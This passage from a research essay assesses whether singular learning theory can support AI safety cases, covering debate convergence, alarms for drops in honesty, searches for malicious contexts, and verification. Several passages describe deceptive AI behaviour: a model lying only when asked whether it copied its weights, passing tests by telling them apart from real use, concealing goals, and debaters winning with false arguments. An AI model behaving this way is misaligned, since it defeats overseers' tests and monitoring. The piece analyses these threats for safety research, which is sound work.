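I think this step is logically sound, but the evidence for it so far is mixed. Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to look for attention heads that respond to the place where the nesting goes wrong. Networks with such heads usually did check nesting on unfamiliar strings, so the structure had predictive value. But some of these heads worked against the nesting rule rather than carrying it out. Switching a head off also affected familiar strings in ways that were only weakly related to how it affected unfamiliar ones. The leftover circuit in the one-layer networks had no detectable effect on familiar data.

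Li and colleagues were also comparing networks with known alternative behaviours, which is much easier than working out what an unfamiliar network might do. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data as a promising use of interpretability, but says that detecting failures to generalise remains a significant challenge.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote Sumio Watanabe's warning that the role of a parameter in a singular model isn't uniquely determined, so we can't check the parameters to find out whether the model has learned what its designer intended. They take this as a reason to study structure instead of individual weights. It also means that the structure has to be the same across equivalent sets of parameters, and that researchers have to show that their measurements capture all of it.

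### Premises that would close the gap

Several premises would each extend a typical-case result, though most would extend it only part of the way.

| Extra premise | What it would add | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Every input of concern makes up at least a known share of the data | A limit on the divergence for each input | True of small, closed tasks; false for open-ended prompts |
| New inputs could have occurred in training, have the same right answers and are at most *R* times as common | An average bound after a shift | Follows mathematically, but attackers needn't respect the conditions |
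| Training draws networks roughly from the posterior | Application of posterior results to real training runs | A hypothesis with some support from small experiments |
| Dangerous networks have a known, tiny share of the posterior | A bound on the chance of getting one | Not established for large networks |
| Nobody has altered the data or the weights | Exclusion of tampered networks | A question of security, which SLT can't settle |
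| The measured structure fixes the network's behaviour on every input in the set | A worst-case claim over those inputs | Not established for SLT's measurements |

On a small enough task, the premise about frequencies does turn an average-case bound into a worst-case bound. Addition on a 53-hour clock has only 2,809 possible pairs of inputs. If all pairs are equally common and the average divergence is 10⁻⁶ nats, the divergence on any one pair is at most 0.0028 nats. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so almost none of them can be frequent enough for the bound to be useful.

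Wang and Murfet say that the link between gradient descent and the posterior is a hypothesis, and they regard their own results as further support for it. In September 2026, Levine listed the link as an open problem even for deep linear networks, where researchers can write down both the path of training and the geometry. The problem is hard partly because training pauses at points that aren't minima, where the usual definition of the LLC doesn't apply. Levine asks for a definition that applies at these points, and for a proof or refutation that the LLC defined this way rises as the loss falls. Even if the link were proved, we would still have only a posterior, and so only a typical-case claim about networks.

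Another of Levine's problems simplifies the coin game to one dimension, with the coin appearing in a random place in a small fraction of training episodes. The problem is to find the probability that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent will go right instead of towards the coin. For linear policies, the answer is known and depends on how the inputs are encoded rather than on the random starting weights. Levine describes the problem as open for networks of finite width, even those with only two hidden units. We are therefore a long way from a theory that can predict when a language model will stop being honest.

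One method can prove worst-case claims about inputs, but it doesn't use λ. Yoshinori Watanabe demonstrates it on a tiny ReLU network with one output, where a positive output counts as unsafe. The method takes a box of inputs and calculates an interval that must contain every possible output. The first interval ran from −0.05 to 0.99, so it couldn't rule out an unsafe output. The method then divided the box into 31 smaller ones and proved that no input in the original box was unsafe. The proof covers any input an adversary could choose from that box, and it applies to the particular network being checked, regardless of how it got its weights.

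The computation required can grow extremely fast with the size of the network, since the general problem is NP-hard. The method also needs an exact definition of "unsafe" and a stated set of inputs. These are easy to give when "unsafe" depends on the sign of a number, but much harder when it means helping someone plan a crime. *Defining alignment research* argues that even specifying non-trivial safety properties formally, let alone verifying them, would take significant research breakthroughs.

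## What part could they play in a safety argument?

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Whoever writes it states a claim, splits it into premises that together imply it, and gives separate evidence for each. The operator of a cable car might claim that no cabin will fall this season. One premise is that the cable can hold five times the heaviest load, which engineers can support by pulling samples until they snap. Pull tests can't support another premise, that inspectors will notice broken wires before the cable has lost much strength.

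Pull tests are typical-case evidence, because they are done on samples from the factory and not on the cable over the valley, but they still belong in the argument. SLT could contribute to a safety case for an AI system in the same way. Its value would depend on the other premises. If the case has four premises and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. Reducing the doubt about one premise to 1% would only lower that maximum to 16%.

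UK AISI's questions about debate between AI systems imply a safety case with roughly these premises:

| Premise | Main evidence needed | Possible use of SLT |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty is the winning strategy | A proof, and experiments with judges | None proposed |
| Training has found that strategy | Measurements of the trained network | Checking convergence |
| Errors stay as rare in use as in training | A comparison of the two settings | Warning of changes in honesty; finding data that brings out bad behaviour |
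| The remaining errors are tolerable | An analysis of the harm they could do | None proposed |

All the uses in the last column are open questions from the agenda of the Alignment Project, a funding programme. The question about convergence is for learning theory in general, while the others mention learning coefficients or susceptibilities by name.

### Has training converged?

Proofs about debate usually describe an equilibrium, in which neither debater could do better by changing only their own strategy. UK AISI points out that the safety properties then hold only if training gets close enough to the equilibrium. It asks whether learning theory can be used to detect that a model is at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss.

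LLC estimates provide a partial test of whether training has converged. A negative estimate suggests that the sampler has found lower losses nearby, but a positive one doesn't show convergence. For example, with the sampling settings used earlier (*nβ* = 1,000 and γ = 100), the loss might rise steeply in 100 directions (μ = 10) and fall gently in one (μ = −0.05). The steep directions add 49.5 to the estimate and the falling one subtracts 0.5, so the result is 49, which looks normal. Researchers could search directly for the direction in which the loss curves down most, but they don't need SLT for that.

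A local minimum may not be an equilibrium anyway. A tennis player may find that every small change to her serve makes it worse, even though a completely different serve would win her more points. In debate, each side's loss also depends on the other side, which is learning too. Elliott and colleagues' theorem about agents doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a fixed environment.

To support the premise, researchers would first have to show, in games small enough to solve exactly, that some measurement separates training runs that reached the equilibrium from runs that stalled. Then they would need a reason to trust the measurement in games nobody can solve.

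Even perfect convergence wouldn't help if honesty isn't the winning strategy. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate and was UK AISI's chief scientist until this year, gave an example in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the problem. Debaters could win by giving a long, complicated and false argument in which neither side could find the mistake. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that other ways of using AI to supervise AI could have the same problem.

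Suppose all this works and the debaters are honest in 99.9% of cases. That may be fine for a system that handles refunds. But UK AISI calls a setting "high-stakes" if even one error could cause large-scale harm. In such a setting, a system that makes 10,000 decisions with independent errors is almost certain to make at least one error. To keep the chance of any error below 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in a million. Checking convergence can show that training has reached the promised error rate, but it can't lower that rate.

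The institute suggests two other ways to deal with the remaining errors. Developers could run something like further training on the actions a system is considering before it takes them. Or they could let the system decline questions when it is unsure, though its later training would then lack its answers to those questions.

### Warning of a change in honesty

UK AISI also asks whether learning coefficients, measured during pretraining or fine-tuning, can predict sudden changes in capability or honesty. To do so, the coefficients have to change before the behaviour does. In the cheese experiment, the estimated coefficient rose at about the same time as the agent's behaviour changed, which is useful for confirming a change but not for predicting it.

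Cullen and colleagues' grokking results are more encouraging in one respect, because an LLC estimated from training data alone reflected a change in how the networks treated unseen inputs. But the networks were only doing addition modulo 53, which is far removed from honesty.

A change in the LLC also doesn't indicate what has changed. Suppose developers save 1,000 checkpoints and honesty drops at two of them. If an alarm based on the LLC goes off at 90% of the real drops and 5% of the other checkpoints, they will get about 50 false alarms and at most two real ones. This is acceptable if each alarm only leads to an afternoon of tests. But a model that hides its dishonesty may pass those tests, and the developers would then have good reason to dismiss a real alarm as one of the 50 false ones.

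A safety case would rely mostly on the alarm not going off, so the most important thing to measure is how often honesty drops without triggering it. Researchers could estimate this by making networks dishonest at known points in training, for example by changing the fine-tuning data, and recording their predictions before looking at the behaviour. They should also check whether the LLC does better than signals that take less compute, such as the loss. The result would still apply mainly to dishonesty like the kind they induced.

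The institute also asks a more ambitious version of this question, and knows of no earlier work on it. It would like a statistic that indicates when a model is concealing a goal that differs from its training objective, and a way to forecast the scale at which that statistic would spike. It also asks how little developers could record during training and still detect such goals afterwards.

These warnings also depend on averages, so they can miss a rare but serious error. A model might once have given a false answer to one question in a thousand, and now give one only when someone asks whether it has copied its own weights. It has become more honest on average, but it now lies about the thing that matters most. Researchers could estimate the LLC on a narrower set of data, such as questions about the model's own actions, where this failure would affect the average more, but they would have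 to think of including the right questions.

### Finding data that brings out bad behaviour

The third proposal concerns a problem called "eliciting bad contexts". UK AISI wants to know whether a model contains enough information for someone to construct situations in which it might behave maliciously. Developers could then include those situations in training, so that the model would meet fewer new ones in use. The institute asks whether susceptibilities can help identify what change in the training data would produce a given change in behaviour.

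A bad context is an input to a finished model, not a change in its training data, so susceptibilities would help with the search only if the training examples that increase a behaviour resemble the prompts that trigger it. That is plausible, but researchers would have to show it, ideally with models in which they had planted the bad behaviour themselves.

The bad behaviour also has to appear in at least one sampled network. A susceptibility is a covariance, so if no sampled network ever gives a malicious answer, the estimate is zero for every training example. If one in 10,000 parameter settings near the trained network misbehaves visibly, a sample of 2,000 independent settings would miss all of these about 82% of the time. Researchers also need prompts on which to measure the misbehaviour, which are the prompts they were trying to find.

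Another difficulty is that susceptibilities only cover small changes in the data. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) describes them as the first correction in a series and suggests that larger shifts may require only a few more terms. Hoogland notes that physicists rarely need to go far beyond the second term.

This wouldn't work for a phase transition, which is what the research programme began with. Suppose the posterior favours a harmless solution over a harmful one by 20 nats, and a shift in the data steadily removes that lead. By the end of the shift, the harmful solution has a probability of one half. But the first two corrections, calculated before the shift, predict a probability of about 5 in 10 million, because the harmful solution starts with so little weight that it hardly affects either of them.

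Searches of this kind are more useful for refuting a safety claim than for supporting one. Finding a single malicious context, by any method, disproves the claim that there are none. To support a claim about the average error rate, a search may only need to find the common problems most of the time. For a high-stakes use, finding nothing is good evidence of safety only if the search would have found even a very rare problem.

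### Boilers and pressure tests

In the same talk, Hoogland gives a more detailed version of the steam-engine comparison. In 1817 the boiler of a steam packet exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A select committee of the House of Commons recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests. Hoogland's modern equivalents are more interpretable model designs, guardrails, and tests for dangerous capabilities. The committee also wanted long-term research into how engines would behave as temperatures and pressures rose.

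The first safety measures in this story came from experience. Hoogland says the deeper understanding, from thermodynamics and later theories of how mechanical systems suddenly rupture, came two to five decades later. A delay like that is worrying if AI safety also has to wait for a theory. Irving thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years, and defended that view when 80,000 Hours asked about it, while hoping for slower progress.

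Pressure tests work because pressure is a single quantity, and a sound boiler that holds at twice its working pressure will normally hold at anything lower. These reasons don't carry over very well to AI, because prompts have no similar scale. Two prompts that differ by one word can get a safe answer and a dangerous one, so testing a language model on harder prompts than it will meet in use doesn't guarantee a safety margin.

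The other reason is that a boiler responds to pressure the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. If a model runs through 10,000 independent test episodes without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such tests is below about 3 in 10,000. But if the model can tell tests from real use, no number of tests can put a limit on its failure rate in real use. Hoogland raises the same worry about deceptive models.

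Hoogland's answer is again to study internal structure, but SLT's measurements may still have the same problem. An LLC estimate depends on the loss on the chosen data. If certain weights have an effect only in real use, changing them doesn't affect that loss, so the sampler moves them as freely as weights that do nothing. Researchers would need data realistic enough to activate them, which a good behavioural test also needs. Researchers would have a better chance of detecting these weights if the weights also affected the model's output on ordinary data, because changing them would then change the loss.

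### What Resolution means by higher confidence

Resolution's founders include Irving, Murfet and Hoogland. Irving explained that they dropped its original name, Sequent, after two weeks because they had discovered a formal verification startup with the same name.

Resolution aims for "higher confidence" in alignment than the leading AI companies' current methods can provide, though its launch post doesn't set a numerical target. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, it wants to have principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in training and evaluations will carry over to situations that developers can't easily control, such as long tasks in the outside world. This mostly concerns the third premise of the debate safety case, that errors stay as rare in use as in training.

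Resolution plans to pursue several lines of research at once, any of which could fail. Irving lists learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, the "personas" that models adopt, agent foundations and philosophy. Research directors will report to Irving and have a good deal of autonomy. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028, and to automate much of the work with AI agents. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes the head of Coefficient Giving as calling the $160 million award its biggest technical AI safety grant so far. Resolution decided against joining an AI company partly so that it could speak loudly if it found only obstacles.

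Irving told 80,000 Hours that a success for Resolution might be to identify an obstacle to one of the methods AI companies rely on, then show, by a proof or a small experiment, that one algorithm gets past it and another doesn't. That result would be useful evidence for a premise in someone else's safety case, but the companies would still have to make the better algorithm work on their own systems. Irving says nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight would work for superintelligent systems, even in a toy setting.

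Critics doubt that this is achievable in time. In an August debate with Irving (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI said he suspected that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Resolution's main published result on SLT so far is mathematical. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that its AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Hironaka's theorem on resolving singularities, which guarantees that the change of coordinates used to find λ exists. A researcher and some agents prepared a 112-page plan, which other agents carried out in the proof-checking language Lean. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced around 600,000 lines of code.

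Mathematicians had accepted Hironaka's theorem for decades, so the proof adds little to a safety case. The serious doubts are about whether trained networks meet the theorems' assumptions, and whether samplers stay close enough to the trained weights to measure anything useful. Resolution says it has already used the new library to extend parts of SLT, and hopes to automate more of the theory, including the theory of sampling. A proof that a practical sampler gives accurate estimates under realistic conditions would be much more valuable to a safety case.

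The Gradient Institute is also working on this application. It employs Liam Carroll, a researcher jointly funded by Timaeus, to build tools for AI safety assurance using SLT.

### Guarantees that don't depend on the network

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) wants researchers to specify safety properties in advance and invent mechanisms whose guarantees they can analyse before deployment, as cryptographers do. RESI regards testing as crucial for finding failures, but argues that testing can't show that important kinds of failure are absent. Resolution, by contrast, is willing to draw some confidence from theorems whose assumptions don't strictly hold for real systems, and to use experiments to narrow the gap.

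Suppose a hospital lets an AI order tablets through a dispenser that never releases more than ten per patient per day. If the dispenser works, the limit holds even if the AI is hostile, and nobody needs to estimate a learning coefficient. But the limit doesn't ensure that the patient gets the right tablets, and if the hospital installs a second dispenser, the patient could get twenty a day. RESI plans to study which guarantees survive when people combine mechanisms into larger systems.

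The hospital could use both kinds of evidence in one safety case. UK AISI asks whether theory can bound the worst harm a system's mistakes could cause. In the hospital, those mistakes range from a typo in a discharge note to a hundredfold overdose. If the dispenser rules out the overdose and the remaining mistakes are minor, an average error rate is a reasonable requirement, and a typical-case result from SLT might help support it. It is much harder to find an equivalent of the ten-tablet limit for an AI that does open-ended research.
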